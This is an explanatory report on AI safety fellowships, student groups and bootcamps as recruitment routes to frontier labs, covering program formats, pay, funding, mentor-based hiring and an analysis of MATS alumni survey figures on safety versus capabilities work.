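# AI safety fellowships and student groups as recruitment routes to frontier labs

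## The programs and the jobs their alumni take

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes in which people lose control of the systems they built. It covers machine learning research, computer security, law and policy. The field is small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that it had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. A network of student clubs, courses, bootcamps and research placements has grown around the field to train newcomers. People in the field call this work fieldbuilding, and funders also call it capacity-building.

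Kairos and Constellation, two nonprofits that train many of these fellows, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, plus around 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. On those figures, one year's trainees could outnumber the whole field the year before, so what they choose to do next will strongly influence the field's makeup.

Some alumni join frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. People disagree about whether this is the purpose of the programs or a flaw in them. Much of the disagreement depends on how many alumni join these labs and what they do there.

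### From the student club to the fellowship

The first program most students can encounter is a university group, a student-run club that offers reading groups, talks and projects on AI safety. Such a group can lead to a fellowship and a job. At Harvard, for example, Adam Kaufman joined a reading group offered by the Harvard AI Safety Team. At one of the club's retreats, Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris, who heads the nonprofit Redwood Research, then applied to a fellowship called MATS, spent it at Redwood and took a job there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes this story among nine from people in the field. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, concedes that the selection is somewhat cherry-picked. The stories are good evidence that such routes exist, but not of how common they are.

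Kairos funds many of the clubs through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which, despite its name, supports student organizers and is not a research placement. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, a new group gets $500 to start, then a budget that its organizers draft with a mentor, usually someone who has run a group before. The money pays for meals, room bookings and merchandise. Some graduate students also get a stipend for their time. Open Philanthropy used to fund the organizers directly before handing that role to Kairos. Kairos later reported that the network had grown from a few dozen groups to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in grants.

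Introductory courses require a little more commitment. The best known come from BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that started in 2022 and has raised $35 million. Its free entry course, *AGI Strategy* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most mental work), takes 25 hours, either in five days or over five weeks. Each of the five units has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call in which about eight participants discuss the material with a facilitator. BlueDot says it has trained 12,000 people across all its courses, which include longer ones on technical safety and biosecurity. It also lets student societies run its curricula themselves, largely without asking permission, as long as they market them under a distinct name (BlueDot Impact, 2026).

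Bootcamps teach technical skills quickly. ML4Good runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people at a time, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. It covers tuition, lodging and meals at its summer 2026 camps, but most participants pay for their own travel. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is longer and harder to get into. It received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 session in London, and 26 people finished. The session began with an optional week on the basics of neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do). Participants spent the last week on a project of their own. ARENA covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals.

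ARENA's staff select applicants partly on technical aptitude and partly on how likely they are to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. They need the second criterion because, as they acknowledge, the course teaches skills that apply to both. For example, someone who can build a language model from scratch and train it with reinforcement learning is useful to a safety team and to a general AI development team.

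Many people do part-time research next, because it fits around a degree or a job. Kairos runs SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which matches beginners with experienced researchers for three-month remote projects. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week and don't need research experience. Of the about 130 projects offered in spring 2026, about 58 dealt with alignment, evaluations and AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it may be working against its users). About 45 dealt with policy and governance, and a team building the next model has little direct use for that training.

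AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program funded by donations. Participants join a project team, attend weekly meetings and work 10 hours a week; the eleventh edition listed 27 public projects. When it has the money, the camp pays $1,500 to each research lead and $1,000 to each team member who says it would help, giving priority to leads and then to people in low-income countries. It also supports projects that labs are unlikely to hire from, including advocacy for slowing AI down.

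The last group of programs is the full-time fellowships. A fellowship is a funded or mentored research placement of fixed length, usually a few weeks to six months. SPAR also fits that definition, but the full-time fellowships fill the working week and pay enough to live on.

The largest program is MATS, which 80,000 Hours traces to a part-time project by Stanford students. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or an outside group such as Redwood. A research manager helps keep the project moving. Fellows receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and, on technical tracks, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. More than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, which lasts 6 to 12 months and pays $7,680 a month. With an extension, the fellowship lasts roughly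 nine to fifteen months in total.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses several safety organizations, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, fellows receive $8,400 a month, and those in the empirical stream get about $15,000 a month for computing. The other stream covers strategy and governance, with mentors from funders, think tanks and policy groups. None of the mentors listed for it works at a frontier lab. Three mentors in the empirical stream work at frontier labs (OpenAI and Anthropic), and all three take part through safety fellowships that their employers run.

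Several British programs have a similar format. At LASR Labs in London, small teams spend 13 weeks taking one research project from idea to publication. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the stipend as £15,000, plus food, office space and travel support. LASR Labs works from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where ARENA holds its bootcamps and where Pivotal, which runs another research fellowship, also has people. ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, pays its fellows for 10 weeks of research in governance, technical governance or technical safety. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs summer fellowships in London and Washington, and the London one now has a track for people in communications, operations and program management. Some people do more than one program. Catherine Brewer, another of Bergal's nine, went from Oxford's effective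 altruism group to ERA (under an earlier name), then to GovAI, and then to a job in AI governance at Open Philanthropy.

### Money and demand

Coefficient Giving funds a large part of this sequence. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the team's 11 staff make up a third of the organization's grantmaking capacity on AI. According to Bergal, the team's biggest grantees include MATS, Constellation, BlueDot, LISA, 80,000 Hours and several university groups. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which Kairos (2026) calls one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety fieldbuilding. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, has 12 now and plans to have 18 by the end of the year.

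The number of applicants has risen faster than the number of places. SPAR's autumn 2026 round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500. Kairos considers many of the extra applications weak, though the number of strong ones has also grown. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. It had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to Nathan Labenz's introduction of its co-director Ryan Kidd in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. MATS counted 631 alumni by the time it opened applications for winter 2027.

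Adding these totals together could count some people more than once. Kaufman is an alumnus of both the Harvard club and MATS, and Brewer is an alumnus of two fellowships and a student group. Each program can truthfully list them among its successes, so a funder that supports all of these programs may see the same career reported several times.

### Five destinations

Alumni of all these programs end up in one of five places.

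| Destination | What belongs in it | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Lab safety team | A job at a frontier lab, on a team whose stated purpose is alignment, interpretability, safety evaluation or safeguards | A safety researcher whose methods also make the product sell better |
| Other work at a frontier lab | Any other job at such a company, from training new models to sales, policy or operations | A security engineer who guards a model against theft |
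| Independent safety work | Safety or governance work in a nonprofit, government, a university or a safety company, or on a personal grant | A start-up whose customers are the labs |
| Further training | Another fellowship, an extension of the same one, or a degree | A doctoral student who does safety research full time |
| Work outside the field | Everything else, including a return to the old job | A software engineer who helps run a local safety group at weekends |

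The second row includes more than capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, is nearly always capabilities work. A lab's lawyers and recruiters are harder to classify. They help the lab build models by keeping the company running, but few critics of the programs are mainly concerned with them. Counting all alumni "at labs" as capabilities workers therefore overstates how many do that work, though treating every lab job as a safety job would understate it.

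Further training is temporary. Because extensions are so common at MATS, much of a cohort would still be in training a month after it ends, but two years later those people would be spread across the other four rows. People also change lab jobs. After a degree at Cambridge, Neel Nanda interned at two academic institutes and at DeepMind, took a job at Anthropic and now works at Google DeepMind. A placement figure therefore needs a date, and ideally there would be separate figures for the first job after the program and the present job.

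### Employer, team and task

Sorting people into the five rows requires knowing their employer, their team and what they do there. Published figures often give only the employer. BlueDot Impact, for instance, lists places where its alumni work, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the top and NATO and Time further down. It doesn't name their teams, so a reader can't tell a graduate who tests models for dangerous behavior from one who sells subscriptions. LASR Labs is more helpful because it mentions alumni on OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team, which is enough to put them in the first row.

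Combining the facts too early can also mislead readers. MATS's analysis of its 2025 alumni survey has one column for people at an "AI safety org" and another for people at a "frontier lab". Among the 18 respondents whose most recent cohort was 8.1, the figures are 94% and 100%, respectively, so nearly everyone is in both. Whatever the columns measure, they don't separate alumni who went to labs from those who went elsewhere.

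Even a team's name may not show what its members do. Suppose an alumnus describes a job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The person could be on either of two teams, or in a group between them. A friendly analyst would count the job under lab safety teams and a suspicious one under other lab work, both in good faith. To classify it correctly, they would need to know the person's tasks. Perhaps the person filters information about dangerous biology out of the training data, or studies how early training shapes the values a model shows later. Or perhaps the person spends four days a week making the next model more capable and the fifth in alignment meetings. These would be very different results for a program meant to reduce risk.

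Vague job titles are only part of the difficulty, because some methods serve both safety and capabilities. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training. ARENA teaches it as the dominant alignment method in use today, but it also helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Labenz and Kidd spent part of their interview on whether anyone can cleanly separate safety work from capabilities work. Recording the task won't solve that problem, but it lets analysts with different views agree on what someone does all day and argue only about whether it helps.

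### Three answers

People disagree about whether the programs mainly supply staff for the labs' safety teams, for the labs' wider workforces, or for work outside the labs. Each view has some support in how the programs are designed.

The first reason to think that alumni join lab safety teams is who mentors them. MATS fellows can spend three months working under a researcher from Anthropic or OpenAI on problems that the researcher's own team cares about, and Larkin says the program frequently leads to lab roles. Gabriel Wu, who directed Harvard's student group and now works on alignment at OpenAI, is an example consistent with this view. If this view is right, the programs recruit for the part of each lab that works on risk, and the next question is how much good those teams can do.

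Critics suspect that the wider workforce gains more. When Kairos announced its $50 million, one reader asked in the comments how it would make sure that the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster. This worry has two versions, which require different evidence. In the first, alumni take capabilities jobs, which good placement data would show. They have incentives to do so, because their skills carry over and AI companies can pay some employees millions of dollars, which safety organizations cannot match. In the second, alumni stay on safety teams, but their work removes obstacles that would have slowed the company down. Counting job titles could not detect this. Someone who runs a university group replied that Kairos screens hard for people who care about the outcome and helps them think through whether to work at a lab at all. That reply addresses the first version more than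 the second.

Others hold that the programs mainly produce independent safety work. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without MATS. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, grew out of Astra. MATS credits its alumni with founding more than 30 initiatives. Many participants in SPAR, ERA, GovAI and Astra's strategy stream train for governance work, where the natural employers include think tanks and governments.

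All three could be true of different programs. An ARENA graduate who has just learned to train language models and a GovAI fellow who has spent a summer on policy look for different jobs. The meaning of "mainly" also depends on what is being counted. In a table of placements, Hobbhahn counts as one person in the independent row, the same as any junior hire, although Apollo has gone on to employ others. An alumnus who made an important advance in pretraining would also count as one person.

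## How a fellowship leads to a job offer at a lab

Fellowships lead to jobs largely because AI safety employers like to hire people whose work they have already seen. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They were most persuaded by having worked with a candidate directly or by a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, and considered this better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Teichman collected impressions rather than statistics, and MATS has an interest in the answer because it runs fellowships. But Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for their own fellowships, so some employers evidently do value seeing a candidate's work before hiring.

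The interviewees pointed to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, and a team can't fix that quickly with money. A bad hire uses up time the team can't spare. Employers therefore want people who will need little help, which is hard to judge from a résumé.

### From first project to job offer

MATS's Anthropic stream, a set of projects that share a pool of mentors, is one example of this process. According to MATS's *Anthropic*, a description of the stream for applicants, one application reaches all the Anthropic mentors. MATS may also send the candidate's references a form with its own questions. In the first week, Anthropic runs a session where researchers pitch projects. MATS expected dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations at the summer 2026 session. Fellows spend about a week trying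 out ideas before they state their preferences. From the second week, the researcher who pitched a fellow's project is the main mentor and meets the fellow weekly.

After three months, the mentor knows how fast the fellow works, how they react when an experiment fails, and how much help they need, which an interviewer would struggle to learn in an afternoon. Many fellows then continue with the same mentor on an extension of up to a year. Few employers can observe a candidate for that long before deciding whether to hire them.

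The mentor's own team may then offer the fellow a job, or the mentor may recommend the fellow to someone else. Employers value recommendations from well-known safety researchers because they know how those researchers judge people. Academic references are less useful because, as one of Teichman's interviewees put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some employers would like mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of every fellow, covering research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. These evaluations would help most when the employer doesn't know the mentor.

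Fellows also leave with a recognized name on their résumé and often a paper. MATS credits its alumni with more than 215 publications. A paper lets employers judge the work of a fellow they have never met, but the mentor is often a coauthor. Employers can't easily tell whether the fellow or the mentor had the idea or fixed the experiment when it went wrong, so they may still want to ask the mentor.

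Contacts can matter years later. Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, spent part of a doctorate as a visiting researcher at New York University, working with Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman. Korbak later worked at Anthropic, where Perez and Bowman are now. The visit wasn't a fellowship, and nothing shows that the contact led to the Anthropic job, but the case fits the pattern employers described to Teichman.

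Employers disagree about how long a trial should last. Some told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which could screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Adopting the shorter format would make a program more useful for recruiting but less useful for training. That difference should matter to the program's funders. MATS relies on donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, so when a lab hires a MATS fellow, charitable money has helped pay for the trial.

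### Where the mentors work

This way of hiring favors employers with many mentors. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, a lab with 18 mentors would see about 22 fellows at work and could make offers to the best few. A nonprofit with one mentor would see one or two, and might have to rely on other people's recommendations to judge the rest. Mentors also tend to offer projects close to their own research, so a fellow has already learned part of the job by the time a position opens.

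By a rough count from MATS's lists, about three in ten of its mentors work at frontier labs. The Anthropic stream has 11 named mentors, all at Anthropic. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, which describes a similar stream, tentatively lists 18 at OpenAI. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind ran streams in summer 2026. That makes 31 people from a pool of roughly 100. The lists may not all belong to the same cohort, and other mentors may work at labs too, so the share in any one cohort could be somewhat different.

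The number of mentors also isn't the number of fellows they supervise. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 MATS fellows over the years.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg collected the public project and mentor lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and sorted the projects by research theme, treating each project as a bet on where the field should go. Sorting the same lists by the mentors' employers would show which organizations are making those bets and are the first to evaluate the people trained on the projects.

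Most of the lab mentors describe jobs in alignment, interpretability, monitoring, robustness or security, and none names a pretraining team. If they hire the fellows they supervise, they will mostly hire them into lab safety teams. A few cases are less clear because the work could make a product both safer and more attractive. One OpenAI mentor works on model personality, post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and personalization. The OpenAI stream also lists projects on synthetic training data and on turning safety research into tools for Codex, the company's coding agent.

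Independent organizations use the same route. In summer 2026, MATS offered fellows places with Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit LawZero and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. These organizations have fewer mentors than the labs, but most ARC fellows work on several projects and some have several mentors, so even a small organization can get more than one opinion of a candidate.

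MATS has some choice over how many fellows go to lab mentors, because prospective mentors ask for more fellows than it has places for. For the winter 2025 program, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total. Even the summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, had only 120 places.

People whose first job is outside the labs may later join one. Fabien Roger, a mentor at Anthropic, used to work at Redwood, and Ollie Matthews, a mentor at OpenAI, came from the UK AI Security Institute.

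### Anthropic Fellows

Labs can also run the whole trial themselves. Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024, after about a dozen research projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. The first cohort was to start in March 2025. Fellows would work full time with Anthropic researchers without becoming employees, and each was supposed to produce a paper as first or joint first author by the end.

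Anthropic reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% went on to join the company full time. If the cohort kept to its planned size, that is roughly five to seven hires, and one more or one fewer would change the percentage by seven to ten points. The figure doesn't show which teams the fellows joined. Still, the rate is high for any recruiting program, and it shows that the fellowship worked as a job trial from the start.

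Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote in August 2025 that the Fellows Program, alongside MATS, was probably the company's main recruiting pipeline for safety roles, and that people who wanted such a role should apply. The post was an advertisement, written a week before applications closed, but the leader of a safety team is well placed to know where new colleagues come from.

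Hubinger's claim is about the share of Anthropic's new safety staff who came through these programs, while the 40% figure is the share of fellows whom Anthropic hired. A small program could supply most of a small team's recruits, and a large one could do the same even if most of its alumni worked elsewhere. A critic who wants to know whether labs depend on fellowships therefore needs data on the labs' hires, while a funder who wants to know where fellows go needs data on the fellows.

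### A dispute over the fellows' papers

A critic objected to Hubinger's recommendation, saying that two of the six papers from the latest round were not really about AI safety. One of the two found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. It had a section on alignment, but the critic thought most of the paper had little to do with safety.

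The critic objected more strongly to the other paper, which presented a way to train models on tasks without labeled answers. The researchers wrote that the method could improve the training of frontier models. They also showed that it improved scores on a test of truthfulness and on a test meant to cover helpfulness and harmlessness. The critic considered both tests poor evidence of safety because the first mostly measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and the second consists almost entirely of innocent requests. Moreover, the method works by making a model's answers more consistent with one another, and a model with bad values could be perfectly consistent.

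A defender of the program was willing to assume that, of every six projects, one had nothing to do with safety and another served both safety and capabilities, and still considered this a good ratio. Research often leads to unplanned results, and fellows who couldn't publish them would have nothing to show for months of work. The defender also estimated that the world invests about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety, so a small contribution to capabilities would make little difference.

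The critic answered that applicants should at least know the ratio before they join a program with "AI safety" in its name. Otherwise, a fellow might suddenly have to decide whether to refuse a project. The point is fair even if the defender is right about the ratio. Another defender of the two papers admitted that junior people who want a job can't be expected to stand up to a more experienced mentor. This is a drawback of using a fellowship as a work trial, because the person who proposes the project may also decide whether the fellow gets hired.

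### How the Anthropic program has changed

The program has since grown well beyond its pilot. Fellowships now last four months, and Anthropic runs several cohorts a year, with start dates in May, July and autumn 2026 and in January 2027. Applicants no longer apply only for safety research. A notice for students from USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, lists five tracks:

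- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- economics and policy, at the Anthropic Institute

Anthropic has also changed the program's stated purpose. A posting with a January 2026 deadline said the program was designed to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". For cohorts starting in July 2026 and later, the stated purpose is to "foster AI research and engineering talent". The broader wording may reflect the new tracks, since an economist isn't doing safety research in the usual sense. But it means that being a former Anthropic fellow is no longer a reliable sign that someone trained in AI safety.

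The performance track matters most for counting capabilities workers, because its name suggests work on making models train and run faster and more cheaply, which would mostly make them more powerful. The reinforcement learning track could involve safety or capabilities work. Having separate tracks partly addresses the critic's complaint, because applicants can now see which kind of work they are applying for.

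In its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, Anthropic invites philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy experts to spend four months with its research teams. Fellows "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their own fields. They design tests and reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks used to train a model with rewards.

Some safety researchers have a reason to want this work, even though it looks like capabilities work. In a MATS stream on similar questions, the mentors argue that AI will soon do much of the important work, including alignment research. According to MATS, they think models should get better at careful argument on questions whose answers are hard to check, because ordinary training may neglect or even damage that skill. People may see these fellows as safety researchers or as experts teaching a commercial model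 to do their jobs, depending on whether they accept this argument.

### Programs for senior researchers and outsiders

Anthropic has also adapted the format for people who already have successful careers. The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until November 22, 2026, is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and senior engineers. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months and don't need a background in machine learning. They get a mentor, a computing budget and time to study, and they work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so they earn at least $40,000 for a six-week stay (Anthropic, 2026).

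Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full time afterwards, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". It would like residents to work in San Francisco, and tells applicants that most of its full-time research jobs require moving there. Possible mentors include Hubinger, Perez, Sara Price and Samuel Marks. Perez, Price and Marks also mentor in MATS's Anthropic stream, so they can assess recent graduates through MATS and professors through the Residency.

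If residents stay in the field, the program could ease the shortage of supervisors. A professor who has run a laboratory for ten years knows how to manage researchers and choose problems, which a 23-year-old fellow may need years to learn. The professor may need only a few months to learn how language models work, no longer than the fellow would.

OpenAI's program is newer than Anthropic's and keeps fellows more separate from the company. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6 as a pilot for outside researchers. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, and can work remotely or from Constellation's offices in Berkeley. They must produce substantial work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its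 internal systems.

That restriction protects the company but limits what the mentor can learn about the fellow. A fellow who never touches the internal code can show good research judgment, but not how well they would handle OpenAI's own systems. Most Anthropic fellows are in a similar position, since they mainly use open models and public interfaces. The trial is therefore a better test for research jobs than for engineering jobs. OpenAI presents the fellowship as a way to support independent research and develop talent, and doesn't promise jobs. The first cohort is still at work, so nobody knows yet how many fellows OpenAI will hire.

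The timing of OpenAI's fellowship announcement attracted suspicion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), it appeared on social media hours after an article about OpenAI in *The New Yorker*. The magazine reported that the company had shut down two safety teams, one for superalignment and one for AGI readiness, and that its tax filings no longer named safety among its most significant activities. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI created the fellowship for publicity, and a program with mentors and an office takes time to arrange. The dissolved teams matter more for placement data, because someone who joins a lab safety team may find a year later that it no longer exists, and may stay at the company in a different role.

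### What employers want

Teichman's interviews also help explain which lab jobs are open to fellows. Some technical safety staff at frontier labs research new methods, while others build those methods into products. The second group has to make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This work requires years of software experience and knowledge of the company's systems, so labs mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they know a specialty such as evaluating language models.

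This is only modest evidence that fellowships supply more people to labs' safety research than to the rest of the company, because Teichman asked mainly about technical safety work. The interviews can't show how many fellows take jobs in pretraining or product engineering, and a safety researcher can change teams after joining.

For research jobs, employers currently prefer what MATS calls Iterators, people who run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Perez and the other Anthropic mentors also ask for someone who can run many experiments quickly. But most of the technical organizations Teichman interviewed expected that within two years they would value Connectors more, people who create new lines of research, because AI would do more of the routine experimenting. They also wanted more Amplifiers, who manage projects and help other researchers get more done.

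AI agents are already changing the value of junior hires. Experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and leave code that someone has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. These are forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked the accuracy of the predictions in its 2024 report. Even so, a program that trains only fast experimenters would be taking a risk.

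*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before. By August 2026, the AI agents that people at the company used interactively were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on specialized technical expertise. A long placement shows these qualities better than a coding test does, so fellowships may become more important to labs even as junior jobs become scarcer.

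In governance, employers most wanted people who understand how government works from the inside. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a policy gets made. Teichman interviewed fewer employers in this area, but they preferred placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks to policy projects done alone. A lab mentor can offer little of that experience, so governance fellows have less reason to seek one.

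### Pay and openings

Labs pay their fellows much more than independent programs do. The table converts each program's pay to a monthly figure. The amount for Anthropic Fellows comes from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

| Program | Length | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400, plus housing, meals and travel |
| MATS extension | 6 to 12 months | $7,680 |
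| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $16,700 |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | 4 months | $25,000 to $41,750 |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | About $29,200 to $41,700 |

MATS fellows get free housing in Berkeley or London on top of their stipend. The programs in the last two rows are for people with doctorates or long careers. MATS and Anthropic Fellows are the fairest to compare because both accept people with little experience, and Anthropic pays about two and a half times as much in cash.

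The gap may be wider for permanent jobs. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month. This is an average across the company, and a few very large packages could raise it a lot, so it isn't a reliable guide to what a newly hired safety researcher earns. But even a researcher on a third of the average would cost about $400,000 a year, and few nonprofits could match that for every junior hire. An alumnus with offers from both would give up a lot of money by choosing the nonprofit.

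Many alumni won't have that choice, because junior openings are scarce at both labs and independent organizations. Independent organizations lack supervisors even when they have funding. Teichman also found that some larger organizations have room for more people but cap staff numbers internally. At Anthropic, a smaller share of junior positions doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them, since the company may be growing. Labenz, introducing Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution, said that AI safety remains hard to break into even though many organizations are hiring. Garg has spent months applying for short research posts in the field, mostly without success.

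None of these sources counts the openings, so it's unclear from them whether labs or independent organizations offer more. They do suggest that labs have the money and mentors but increasingly want people who need little training, while independent organizations could use more researchers but have too few senior people to supervise them.

MATS has started the MATS Residency, which may help with the second problem. It gives experienced researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious research agenda without having to join a lab. When the residency ends, MATS supports them for another four to eight weeks while they work out what to do next. Some of them could become the supervisors that independent organizations need, but labs will want to hire them too.

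## What MATS's alumni figures show

MATS has published more about what its alumni do than most programs have. It surveyed them in 2024 and 2025, followed up one small cohort closely, and repeats a few summary figures in its advertisements for applicants. The figures from these sources differ, sometimes widely. Understanding why helps in interpreting any program's placement data, and it narrows down how many MATS alumni could be doing capabilities work.

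### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their careers. Seventy-two people answered, 46% of those asked. MATS published the main percentages that September, and the numbers of people can be calculated from them.

| Current work | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
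| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Anything else | About 21% | About 15 |

The first two rows add up to 78%, which MATS reported as its main result. Taken at face value, the figures mean that 56 people were working on safety and one on capabilities.

But these categories don't match the five destinations. Someone on Google DeepMind's alignment team and someone at a three-person nonprofit would both be in the first row. One reader asked MATS for the share of alumni in any role at a lab. MATS replied that people on labs' safety teams had generally ticked "alignment/control", and that some had also ticked capabilities. It said it was looking up each alumnus's employer, which is usually public, and would share the results separately.

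The first row also combines interns with permanent staff. Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. At most about 25 people therefore reported getting a job this way, so the 35 people in the first row may not all have had permanent jobs.

Some respondents described their work in their own words. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS, and another was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp. Both belong under further training. A third was starting a for-profit safety company, which belongs under independent safety work. A fourth, a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time, belongs outside the field. Such answers can soon go out of date. One PhD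 student, for example, was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

### The capabilities workers

MATS originally gave the capabilities share as 7%, or five people, and later corrected it to one person out of 72. Two of the five hadn't finished the program before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the report's scope. Two others first answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics.

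Adding the two late respondents who work on capabilities would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late. That objection is fair, but it would have been better to add all the late answers and recalculate every percentage.

The three people described their jobs as follows, according to MATS:

- "Pretraining team at Anthropic"
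- "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic"
- "AI safety-boosting startups at Entrepreneur First's def/acc incubator"

MATS didn't say which of them answered in time. Only one did, so at least one of the late respondents worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and perhaps both did. If both did, the 1.4% represents only someone at an incubator for safety start-ups, whom few critics would worry about, and leaves out the two people who worked on pretraining, whom critics would worry about most.

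The correction was honest, and MATS published the late answers, which it could have left out. But anyone who quotes the 1.4% should know that it represents one person, and that two more people would triple it.

### The alumni who didn't answer

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, about 157 were eligible and about 85 didn't answer. The true share of alumni in any kind of work depends on both groups:

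true share = (response rate × share among respondents) + (non-response rate × share among non-respondents)

Nobody knows the last term, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. The true alignment share was therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 worked on alignment, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did. The same calculation puts the capabilities share between 0.6% (one person) and 55% (86 people).

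The table shows these extremes and some cases in between.

| What the 85 non-respondents were doing | Alignment, all alumni | Capabilities, all alumni | Alignment workers per capabilities worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in alignment | 90% | 0.6% | 141 |
| The same mix as respondents | 78% | 1.4% | 56 |
| 60% in alignment, 10% in capabilities | 68% | 6% | 11 |
| 40% in alignment, 20% in capabilities | 57% | 11% | 5 |
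| All in capabilities | 36% | 55% | 0.7 |

The top and bottom rows are close to impossible. Everyone surveyed had chosen to spend months on alignment research, so it is very unlikely that all the non-respondents then moved to capabilities work. It is almost as unlikely that they all stayed in the field, since about a fifth of respondents had not.

The second row is probably too favorable. Alumni who still work on safety are more likely to be in touch with MATS and to want its help with jobs and collaborators, so they have more reason to answer. Someone on a pretraining team may have lost touch, or may expect MATS to be disappointed. A busy researcher on a lab safety team might also ignore the email, which would bias the figure the other way, but that effect is probably smaller.

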